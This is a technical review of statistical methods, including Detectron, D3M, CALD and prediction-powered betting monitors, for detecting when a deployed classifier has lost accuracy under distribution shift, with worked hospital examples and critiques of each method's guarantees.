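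The same reasoning fails when one class really is much more common. Deng and colleagues made some ImageNet classes rarer and found that the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. Average confidence and difference of confidences still tracked accuracy. In the NIH X-rays from the first section, images with pneumonia were only 0.012 times as common as images without it, so the nuclear norm would be hard to interpret there.

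A high R² also doesn't mean that a score gives the right accuracy. If confidence always fell by one point for every three points of accuracy, R² would be 1, but difference of confidences would underestimate every drop in accuracy by two thirds. Deng and colleagues converted the nuclear norm into an accuracy by fitting a line to labelled, artificially corrupted images. Several real datasets fell close to that line, including new photographs, sketches and paintings. Deng and colleagues didn't test unseen subtypes, where the ratio learned from corruptions failed in the calculation above.

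They also tested whether the scores could rank different models on the same unlabelled data. For 45 tumour-detection models, the rank correlation with accuracy on shifted tissue slides was 0.19 for mean confidence, 0.05 for difference of confidences and 0.77 for the nuclear norm. A hospital choosing between these models by either of the first two scores would have done little better than picking at random. On a new set of ImageNet-style photographs, difference of confidences had reached 0.99.

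### An accuracy estimate that was wrong by 43 points

The largest error in these studies comes from *graph neural networks*, which classify the nodes of a network partly from their neighbours. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, added noise to the inputs of five real graphs and tried to recalibrate the models without labels. The method, STAC, works in three steps:

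1. Estimate accuracy by average thresholded confidence, and again by how often the model's answers agree when the inputs and connections change slightly.
2. Keep the lower of the two estimates.
3. Choose a temperature that makes mean confidence equal to that estimate.

On one graph, amazon-ratings, the estimated accuracy was 81% and the true accuracy was 38%. STAC keeps the lower of its two estimates, so both must have been at least 43 points too high. The model probably gave the same wrong answers each time, which would raise the estimates because they treat agreement as a sign of accuracy.

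Plain mean confidence would have been far better. Bahi reports the *expected calibration error*, which groups cases by confidence and averages the groups' absolute differences between confidence and accuracy. This error is never smaller than the overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy. On amazon-ratings it was 8.5 points before recalibration, so mean confidence was within 8.5 points of the true accuracy. STAC raised the error to 43.2 points. It also raised the error on the other four graphs, by at most 5.5 points.

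The results were better when Bahi used labels to choose the temperature. A single temperature then reduced the calibration error to between 0.7 and 2.4 points on every graph. Bahi's theory suggests why one number might be enough. In a simplified two-class model that was calibrated in training, an answer with logit t has confidence σ(t) but accuracy σ(κt) after the shift, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and κ is the same for every case. If κ = 0.5, an answer with a logit of 2 has a confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.73. Dividing every logit by 1/κ, here 2, makes confidence equal accuracy in every case.

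In this model, noisier inputs always make κ smaller, so confidence falls too little. This matches the experiments. As Bahi added noise to another graph, roman-empire, mean confidence went from 7 points below accuracy to 57 points above it. The paper describes the gap as never changing sign, but it did here.

### New classes, attacks and changed labels

**New classes** are comparatively easy to detect from confidence. Kalita and Singh showed photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10, and maximum probability separated the photographs from ordinary test images with an AUC of 0.89. For objects from CIFAR-100, the AUC was 0.85. But average confidence always overestimates accuracy on such images, because none of the ten available answers is correct and average confidence can't fall below 10%.

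Deliberate **attacks** can reverse the usual relation, raising confidence while lowering accuracy. Kalita and Singh made small changes to each image, chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. When they let each pixel change by up to 8/255 of its range, a random attacked image had lower confidence than a random clean one only 2% of the time. Attacks of the same size but with more steps fooled the four networks they examined more closely essentially every time. A one-sided test for a fall in confidence would return a p-value near 1 on a population of such images, even though the network gets almost all of them wrong.

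The distance score, which had failed on unseen subtypes, did better here, with an AUC of 0.88. For the smallest attacks, consistency also beat maximum probability (0.83 against 0.37). An attacker who knew about the consistency check could evade it, but then fooled the network much less often.

A **change in class proportions** can also lower accuracy without lowering consistency. Kalita and Singh removed 98% of the bird and cat images from CIFAR-10's training set and tested on equal numbers of every class. Accuracy was 75%, compared with 86% after training on all the images, and the network recognised only 9% of birds and cats. Mean consistency was 0.92 in both cases. They don't report mean confidence for this experiment, so it isn't clear whether confidence fell.

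If only the **labels** change, the calibration gap grows by the full loss of accuracy. In the closest experiment, from *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) replaced majority labels with the full spread of answers from many human annotators. Temperatures chosen on majority labels fitted the human answers worse than temperatures chosen on those answers. The difference was tiny for photographs and much larger for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

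The change of labels probably doesn't fully explain the language results. In five of the six language comparisons, the temperature chosen on the human answers also gave better calibration against the majority labels. The models may have been overconfident on these sentence pairs, which are unusually ambiguous.

### How much depends on the model and its calibration

Confidence tends to follow accuracy more closely when the training data is more varied. On ImageNet-25, Su and colleagues' ResNet-50 learned "dog" from 117 subtypes and "big cat" from 3. Its accuracy fell from 98.7% on familiar dog subtypes to 96.0% on unseen ones, where its calibration error was 2.2 points. For big cats, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 5.3%, and the calibration error on unseen subtypes was 81 points. Across the 25 categories, the model tended to be much more overconfident on those with fewer training subtypes.

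Categories with many subtypes also tend to have more images, so the researchers ran another experiment that kept the number of images per category fixed. Calibration error rose by 31 points with one subtype per category and by 23 points with four. An average over all categories could hide a failure like the one on big cats, especially if dogs made up most of the deployment population.

Pretraining also helps confidence follow accuracy. When Su and colleagues started from a network already trained on a thousand ImageNet classes, accuracy on unseen subtypes still fell by 28 points, but confidence fell by 14.5 points instead of 11.2. Pretraining raised the distance score's AUC from 0.45 to 0.75. The newer designs trained from scratch had no such advantage. A vision transformer's calibration error rose the most on ImageNet-25 and on one of the two BREEDS tasks, and nearly the most on the other.

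Good calibration on the training population is weak evidence of good calibration after a shift. ResNet-50's calibration error on familiar ImageNet-25 subtypes was 2.5 points before temperature scaling and 1.4 after. On unseen subtypes, the same temperature reduced the error only from 21.7 to 17.8 points. It helped more on iNaturalist, where the error fell from 19.3 to 8.3 points.

Su and colleagues also chose temperatures using labels from the unseen subtypes, which reduced the error on those subtypes to between 2 and 5 points. But these temperatures made the network underconfident on familiar subtypes, where the error rose to about 10 points. A population with both kinds of image would need a different correction for each, and because the results for flagging unseen subtypes were weak, a user couldn't reliably tell which correction an image needs.

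The researchers' further claim that no temperature can improve the ranking of right answers above wrong ones is strictly true only with two classes. With three classes, the order can reverse. The logits (4, 3.9, −4) and (2, 0, 0) from the section on outlier scores have maximum probabilities of 0.52 and 0.79, but at a temperature of 5 these become 0.46 and 0.43. The effect seems small in practice. In Kalita and Singh's tests on four datasets, temperature scaling changed the average AUC for finding errors by at most 0.001.

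## What can detect lost accuracy when labels are few or absent?

A confidence score comes from one fitted model, but several newer tests search for other models that fit the training data equally well and make different predictions on deployment data. If such models are easy to find, the training data don't determine which predictions are right, and the deployed model's predictions may be wrong.

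Suppose that in training, every ill patient has both a shadow on the X-ray and a fever, and no well patient has either. One model diagnoses from the shadow and another from the fever, and both are always right in training. In deployment, 30% of patients have one sign without the other, so the two models disagree about them. Suppose the deployed model uses the shadow. If the shadow is what indicates illness, the model's accuracy stays at 100%, but if the fever is, it falls to 70%. The models disagree on 30% of patients in both cases, so disagreement shows that accuracy could have fallen but not that it has.

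### Detectron

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called Detectron. It works as follows:

1. Hold back some training cases when fitting the deployed model.
2. Take a batch of N deployment cases. Train a new classifier of the same type to give right answers on the training data and, as a much weaker goal, to differ from the deployed model on the batch.
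3. Remove the cases on which the two disagree, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Train at most five in all.
4. Record the share of the batch on which any new classifier disagreed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on 100 random batches of N held-back training cases. These 100 shares form the *null record*, which shows how much disagreement to expect when nothing has changed.
6. Raise an alarm if the deployment share exceeds the 95th percentile of the null record.

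With K classes, the penalty for agreeing with the deployed model's answer k is

−[1/(K − 1)] · Σ log p_j, summed over every class j except k

where p_j is the new classifier's probability for class j. The penalty is lowest when the classifier divides its probability equally among the other classes. Each deployment case has a weight of 1/(N + 1). With 50 cases, disagreeing on all of them is therefore meant to count for less than one right answer on a training case.

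The new classifiers are trained on the same deployment cases used to evaluate them, but this doesn't bias the comparison, because the null record comes from applying the same procedure to held-back training cases.

The table shows how often a variant of Detectron detected three real shifts at a 5% false-alarm rate. For each case, this variant averages all the classifiers' predictions and computes the entropy of the average. It then uses a KS test to compare the entropies. The rival in each column is the best of seven other methods.

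| Shift | Detectron, 10 cases | Best rival, 10 cases | Detectron, 50 cases | Best rival, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 97% | 42% | 100% | 89% |
| A new version of CIFAR-10 | 35% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 45% | 15% | 100% | 98% |

Detectron is good at detecting shifts from very few cases. But accuracy fell under all three shifts tested, so the experiments don't show whether Detectron would also flag a harmless shift. The paper's theorem doesn't show this either, because it proves only that enough extra disagreement implies covariate shift, not lost accuracy.

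The result also depends on the type of model. If the deployed model is very simple, there may be no alternative model that fits the training data and disagrees with it elsewhere, even when the deployed model is wrong. With too much training, a flexible model can learn to disagree on almost every case in any batch, and the difference between the populations disappears. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore stop training early if performance on held-back training cases drops by more than 5%.

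### D3M

Detectron requires keeping the training data and training new models for every batch. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) proposed a less resource-intensive, three-stage test called D3M in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*.

The method trains a neural network whose last layer gives a normal distribution for each logit instead of a single number. The network's class probabilities are averages over draws from these distributions, and it predicts the most probable class.

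Calibration starts with a random batch of held-out training cases. For each case, the method draws logits, turns them into probabilities, and draws a class from those probabilities. It then calculates the share of cases where the drawn class differs from the model's answer. It repeats this many times for the same batch and keeps the highest share. The highest shares from many batches form the null record.

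During deployment, the method calculates the highest share for each batch of cases and raises an alarm if it is above the chosen percentile of the null record.

D3M needs no training data after calibration and never refits the model. However, it draws the logits separately for each case, so a set of draws doesn't correspond to any single model, and D3M isn't really searching for alternative models. If the softmax temperature is 1 and the model's confidence in its answer is c, a drawn class differs from that answer with probability 1 − c. The average disagreement over a batch is therefore one minus the mean confidence. D3M also adjusts the temperature and takes the highest share of disagreements across sets of draws, but it is still close to a test for a fall in confidence, so we should expect the same weaknesses.

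With 50 deployment cases, D3M detected the shift 99% of the time on the tissue slides, 74% on the new CIFAR-10 images and 69% on the heart patients. The last figure had a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs. The comparison with other methods slightly favors D3M because it ran at a 10% false-alarm rate, while the other methods' figures are identical to those in the Detectron paper, which used 5%. The comparison also leaves out Detectron's stronger entropy variant.

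Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on one harmless shift. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then monitored it over later half-year periods. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and added patients of other ages, performance dropped, and D3M and the methods it was compared with all detected the shift.

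#### What D3M's guarantee covers

The theory covers an idealised version of D3M that can search every model with low error on the training population. It assumes two classes and covariate shift only. The false-alarm rate then exceeds the chosen level by at most a small amount, which shrinks exponentially as the training data grow. Given enough cases, the test reliably detects a shift if the maximum disagreement is higher in deployment than in training. Otherwise, its detection rate is at best roughly equal to its false-alarm rate.

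The theory also has to connect disagreement with accuracy, and it does so in one direction. If accuracy has fallen and the true rule is among the models searched, the true rule fits the training data and disagrees more in deployment.

The other direction fails, as in the example of shadows and fevers. The paper includes a lemma that is meant to supply it, on the condition that disagreement with some alternative model rises by at least

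2(κ + ε)

where ε is a limit on the models' error in training and κ is a limit on the *total variation distance* between the populations, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. But "the two models disagree" is itself an event, so its probability can't change by more than κ. The condition can never hold when there is a shift, and the theory therefore gives no assurance that an alarm means lost accuracy.

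### CALD

The newest of these tests, CALD, is for *prior-fitted networks* such as TabPFN and TabICL. These are pretrained models for tabular data that take labelled training cases as part of their input and predict new cases without refitting. *When to Trust a PFN* describes the test:

1. Fix a set of 1,024 labelled training cases for the network to use as input, and another 128 labelled training cases called the *anchor*.
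2. Take a batch of 128 deployment cases and record the network's answers.
3. Adjust the network's final layers for 50 steps, rewarding right answers on the anchor and different answers on the batch.
4. Record the remaining prediction error on the anchor, called the *anchor loss*.
5. Do the same for 50 batches of ordinary training cases, starting from the original network each time, to obtain the null record.
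6. Raise an alarm if the deployment batch's anchor loss is below the 5th percentile of the null record.

A *low* anchor loss is the warning sign, because when the batch is very different from the anchor, the network can change its answers on the batch while continuing to improve on the anchor. When the two are similar, changing the answers on the batch tends to worsen the answers on the anchor.

The mathematics of one step makes this clearer. Let g_a and g_e be the gradients of the anchor loss and the disagreement loss, and let η be the step size. The anchor loss changes by approximately

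−η(‖g_a‖² + ⟨g_a, g_e⟩)

Suppose η = 0.01 and ‖g_a‖² = 4. If the gradients are unrelated, so that ⟨g_a, g_e⟩ = 0, the anchor loss falls by 0.04. If the goals conflict and ⟨g_a, g_e⟩ = −3, it falls by only 0.01.

#### The two guarantees

The first guarantee limits the false-alarm rate to α + 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of batches in the null record and α is the chosen level. For K = 50 and α = 0.05, the limit is 7.0%. The guarantee requires that the calibration and deployment batches be exchangeable when nothing has changed, and that the user fix all settings in advance.

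The main experiments break the second condition, because the researchers chose the step size for each dataset using data they knew had shifted. They also tried a fixed step size, which gave average false-alarm rates of 6.4% to 6.8% under four sets of conditions. Detection was about as good on average, but one AUC fell by 0.23 and another rose by 0.32.

The second guarantee is a theorem that shifted batches have a lower anchor loss on average. Its main condition is

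ε < γ/B

where γ measures how strongly the two goals conflict on ordinary cases, ε measures how much the network's features for shifted cases still overlap with those for the anchor, and B is a constant. The researchers acknowledge that this covers only shifts very far from the training data. They estimated both sides on ten datasets, and the condition failed on all of them. The left side was never below 0.497 and the right side never above 0.0083. The conflict between gradients did differ in the predicted direction on nine of the ten, so the explanation may be right even where the theorem doesn't apply.

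#### Harmful and harmless shifts

The main experiments compare CALD with 15 other methods on 14 datasets. Seven shifts lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points and count as harmful, while the other seven count as harmless. The following rates for CALD and three of the other methods are averages of the published results within each group.

| Method | Harmful shifts detected | Silent on harmless shifts |
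|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Maximum probability | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth, a score based on gradients | 76% | 64% |
| Kernel two-sample test | 94% | 17% |

CALD with TabICL has the best balance in this table, but it detects harmful shifts no better than maximum probability, which needs no extra training. CALD with TabPFN does about as well as GradOrth on harmful shifts and worse on harmless ones. The paper's summary is more favourable partly because it often uses the better of CALD's two versions for each dataset, and a user without labels couldn't tell which one that is.

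Some of the shifts labelled "harmless" also reduced accuracy. The 4.8-point cut-off is a cautious allowance for sampling error with 1,280 cases, not a judgement about how much loss is tolerable. Accuracy on a bank marketing dataset fell from 90.2% to 85.9%, a loss of 4.3 points, which is under the cut-off. With 1,280 independent cases from each population, that loss is more than three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. CALD nearly always raised an alarm on this shift, and the table counts those alarms against it.

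In a further experiment, the researchers required both a CALD alarm and a fall in confidence, to reduce false alarms. They measured the fall as the mean probability given to the true label in training minus the mean confidence in deployment. The experiment used TabPFN with a fixed step size on 15 shifts, including two versions of the tissue slides.

| Alarm rule | Harmful shifts detected | Silent on harmless shifts |
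|---|---|---|
| CALD alone | 80% | 50% |
| Fall in confidence alone | 97% | 76% |
| Both | 77% | 83% |

Testing only for a fall in confidence worked better than CALD alone in both columns, and it detected 20 percentage points more of the harmful shifts than the combination did. The paper emphasises the improvement from the first row to the last, but on these datasets a simple confidence test would have been the better starting point.

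This test also did much better on harmless shifts than maximum probability did in the main experiments, possibly because it looks only for a fall in confidence. On a census dataset where accuracy rose by over nine points, the maximum-probability test always raised an alarm, while this test never did.

#### Changed labels

The researchers also swapped the class labels in ten datasets and left the inputs alone. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. On nine of the datasets, CALD's AUC for detecting the change stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. On the tenth, a dataset of forest types called Covertype, the AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.79 because the sampling had slightly changed the inputs too.

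Changing the class proportions instead barely affected accuracy, but CALD detected the shift with an AUC of at least 0.92 on seven of the ten datasets. CALD's failure to detect the changes that destroyed accuracy follows from the impossibility argument given earlier, and no adjustment to CALD could avoid it.

### Why weekly tests produce false alarms

Detectron, D3M and CALD all limit the false-alarm rate for a single batch. A hospital that runs a 5% test every week has a much higher chance of at least one false alarm over a year. If the weeks are independent, it is

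1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93

The hospital could test each week at a level of 0.05/52, or about 0.001, which keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5%. But it would have to decide in advance how many tests to run, and each test would ignore the earlier weeks. Ten consecutive weekly p-values around 0.06 would together be strong evidence of a problem, but none would trigger an alarm.

*Anytime-valid* monitoring solves both problems by accumulating evidence in a way that limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. One way to construct it is as a series of bets. Suppose the model was 80% accurate in training, and the hospital is worried about a fall to 75%. It labels randomly chosen patients one at a time and starts with an imaginary capital of 1:

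- If the model is wrong, multiply the capital by 0.25/0.20 = 1.25.
- If the model is right, multiply it by 0.75/0.80 = 0.9375.
- Raise an alarm if the capital reaches 20.

If accuracy is still 80%, the expected multiplier is 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.9375 = 1, so the capital doesn't grow on average. If accuracy has risen, the capital shrinks on average. In either case, a hospital that stopped on reaching 20 would have an expected capital of at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore check after every patient, for as many years as it likes, and the total risk of a false alarm never exceeds 5%.

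If the model makes 30 mistakes on the first 100 patients, the capital is 8.8, which is below the alarm threshold of 20, so the hospital keeps monitoring. With 35 mistakes, the capital is 37, and the hospital will already have raised an alarm. If accuracy really is 75%, the capital takes a little over 400 labels on average to reach 20.

This protection slows detection when the model fails late. After 500 patients at 80% accuracy, the capital has typically shrunk to about 0.03. If accuracy then falls to 75%, the alarm takes around 880 further labels instead of 400. Because the bets have a fixed size, the capital also tends to shrink if accuracy falls only to 78%, and the hospital may never detect the loss. More advanced methods spread the capital over bets of many sizes.

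### Sequential monitoring without labels

The same betting idea works for outlier scores. A *conformal martingale* ranks each new score among all earlier scores. If the cases are exchangeable, the ranks are uniform once ties are broken at random, so a bettor can't expect to profit by predicting high ranks. If the bettor's capital grows, that is evidence that the population has changed. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that such changes need not be harmful.

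*Weighted* conformal martingales account for an expected covariate shift by reweighting the training cases in the ranking, as in the accuracy estimates described earlier. The expected shift alone then no longer raises the capital. If the scores are prediction errors, a rise in capital could mean that there is concept shift or that the weights are wrong.

The error-predicting model from *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, mentioned earlier, can also be the basis for monitoring over time. Zhang and colleagues warn that label-free methods of this kind need assumptions that are hard to check. They describe a related method that flags a case when its predicted error is above a threshold. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the error rate is

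share flagged − share flagged but right + share wrong but not flagged

The last two shares require labels, so the method replaces them with the share of training cases that were flagged but predicted correctly (false flags). This gives a valid lower limit on the deployment error rate if the share of false flags in deployment is no larger than the share of false flags in training plus the share of missed errors in deployment.

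Suppose that 12% of all training cases are flagged, 5% are flagged but the model is right, and 3% are wrong but not flagged. The error rate is 12 − 5 + 3 = 10%. In deployment, 25% of cases are flagged, and the method subtracts the same 5% to get an error rate of at least 20%. But if the new patients only look difficult, 15% might be flagged but right and 2% wrong but not flagged. The true error rate would then be 25 − 15 + 2 = 12%, well below the method's supposed minimum of 20%.

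Anytime-valid bounds don't prevent this mistake, because they account for chance variation in the share of flagged cases but not for a change in what a flag means.

### How many labels would confirm a five-point loss?

A random sample of labelled deployment cases measures accuracy directly and can detect every kind of shift, including changed labels. Suppose again that the model's accuracy in training is known precisely to be 80%. The table shows how many labels a single one-sided test needs to detect a drop in accuracy 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

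| Accuracy in deployment | Loss | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 2 points | about 2,530 |
| 75% | 5 points | about 420 |
| 70% | 10 points | about 110 |
| 60% | 20 points | about 30 |

The five-point figure comes from the usual normal approximation:

n = [(1.645 · √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 · √(0.75 × 0.25)) / 0.05]² ≈ 418

A hospital that labels ten patients a week would need about 42 weeks to detect a five-point loss in accuracy but only three to detect a 20-point loss. If it also had to estimate the training accuracy from a sample of the same size, it would need about 860 labels from each population to detect the five-point loss.

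These label counts are only large enough to show that accuracy has fallen. With 420 labels and an observed accuracy of 75%, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 79%. The loss could therefore be from one to nine points, so a hospital that tolerates a loss of three points would need more labels to show that the loss exceeds its limit.

The labels must come from a random sample. Hospitals often confirm a diagnosis only when a doctor is unsure, and the model may do much worse on those patients than on the rest. If accuracy were measured only on them, it would then appear to have dropped even if nothing had changed.

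### Combining a few labels with many unlabelled cases

*Prediction-powered* monitoring uses a second model to reduce the number of labels needed. The second model supplies artificial labels for all the cases, and a small set of real labels corrects for its mistakes. The error estimate is

R = η · S_unlabelled + (E − η · S_labelled)

where E is the deployed model's error rate on the labelled cases, S_unlabelled and S_labelled are the shares of each group on which it disagrees with the artificial labels, and η controls how much the estimate relies on the second model.

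Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the artificial labels on 28% of 1,500 unlabelled patients. Among 100 labelled patients, it disagrees with the artificial labels on 24% and is actually wrong on 20%. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 0.28 + 0.20 − 0.24 = 24%. The labelled patients seem to have been slightly easier than the rest, and the estimate corrects for that.

The estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, though it will be less precise. S_unlabelled and S_labelled have the same expected value when both groups are random samples from the same population, so they cancel on average.

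With the best choice of η, the variance is

1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)

times the variance of an estimate from the labelled cases alone. Here n and N are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled cases, and ρ is the correlation between the deployed model's real errors and its disagreements with the artificial labels. With 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one, the 418 labels for detecting a five-point loss would fall as follows.

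| Correlation | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 418 |
| 0.5 | about 320 |
| 0.8 | about 170 |
| 0.9 | about 100 |

A bad choice of η can increase the variance. If the disagreement rate equals the error rate, for example, setting η = 1 does so whenever the correlation is below about 0.53. Zhang and colleagues estimate the best η from recent data, using only earlier time steps because choosing η to suit the current labels could bias the estimate.

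#### The alarm rule and its guarantee

Zhang and colleagues turn these estimates into an anytime-valid monitor. It averages the error estimates over all time steps so far and raises an alarm when

lower limit on average error in deployment > upper limit on error in training + tolerance

The tolerance is the largest loss the user will accept. If δ₁ is the chance that the training limit is wrong and δ₂ is the chance that the deployment limit is *ever* wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. This bound holds for any kind of shift, including changed labels, and requires no assumption about the second model's quality.

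The lower limit comes from spreading bets over many sizes λ. Let S be the amount by which the sum of the estimates, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, exceeds its expected value. Let V be the sum of the squared differences between each estimate and the average of the earlier ones. The capital is then

∫₀¹ q(λ) · exp(λS + [log(1 − λ) + λ]V) dλ

where q(λ) is the distribution of the capital over the bets. The monitor finds the largest S that keeps this below 1/δ₂, divides it by the number of time steps and subtracts it from the average estimate. Steadier estimates make V smaller and the limit tighter, which is how the unlabelled cases help.

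#### What the experiments found

The experiments used one labelled case and 15 unlabelled cases at each time step, and allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images. In the second, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. The table shows approximate times.

| | Noisy images | Harder questions |
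|---|---|---|
| Average error exceeds the limit | step 600 | step 280 |
| Alarm with prediction-powered monitoring | step 760 | step 500 |
| Alarm with labelled cases only | step 800 | step 530 |

A label-free monitor of the kind described above never raised an alarm in the image experiment. With one label per step, the prediction-powered monitor needed 760 labels instead of 800. After the limit was crossed, its delay in raising an alarm was 20% shorter for the images and 12% shorter for the questions.

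These gains are smaller than the variance formula might suggest. The correction term can push a single estimate below 0 or above 1, so the monitor must allow for a wider range of values, which loosens its limits. Zhang and colleagues show in a simplified setting that the unlabelled data speed up the alarm only if the fall in variance outweighs the looser limits.

A better second model speeds up detection. In the language-model experiment, the average alarm came at step 509 when a small model supplied the artificial labels and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did. When η was chosen from recent data instead of fixed at 1, the alarm came about 19 steps earlier with the small model and 11 steps earlier with GPT-4.1.

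Averaging the error since monitoring began also causes some of the delay. The questions became harder at step 200, but the average took another 80 steps to cross the limit. A model that had worked well for years could fail badly for some time before its long-run average moved much.

The deployed model can sometimes supply the artificial labels itself, but not if the monitor counts only right and wrong answers. The model's predictions would always match its own labels, so both S terms would be zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the squared error of the predicted probabilities when the model supplied the labels. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with step 790 using labelled cases alone.

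### Using outlier scores to choose which cases to label

Confidence can also reduce the number of labels by showing where to look. Suppose the model is highly confident about 70% of deployment patients and wrong on 5% of them, and less confident about the other 30% and wrong on 45% of them. Its overall error rate is

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 17%

Most labels in a simple random sample go to confident answers, which are nearly all correct and so vary little. The hospital could instead label equal numbers of confident and less confident answers and weight their error rates by 0.7 and 0.3. It would need about 35% fewer labels for the same precision.

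The estimate remains unbiased even if confidence is misleading, because the hospital labels random patients within each group and knows each group's size. If the model has become confidently wrong, the labels from the high-confidence group will reveal it, whereas a hospital that labelled only low-confidence patients would miss it. In that case, the estimate could be less precise than one from a simple random sample, because the high-confidence group makes up 70% of patients but gets only half the labels.
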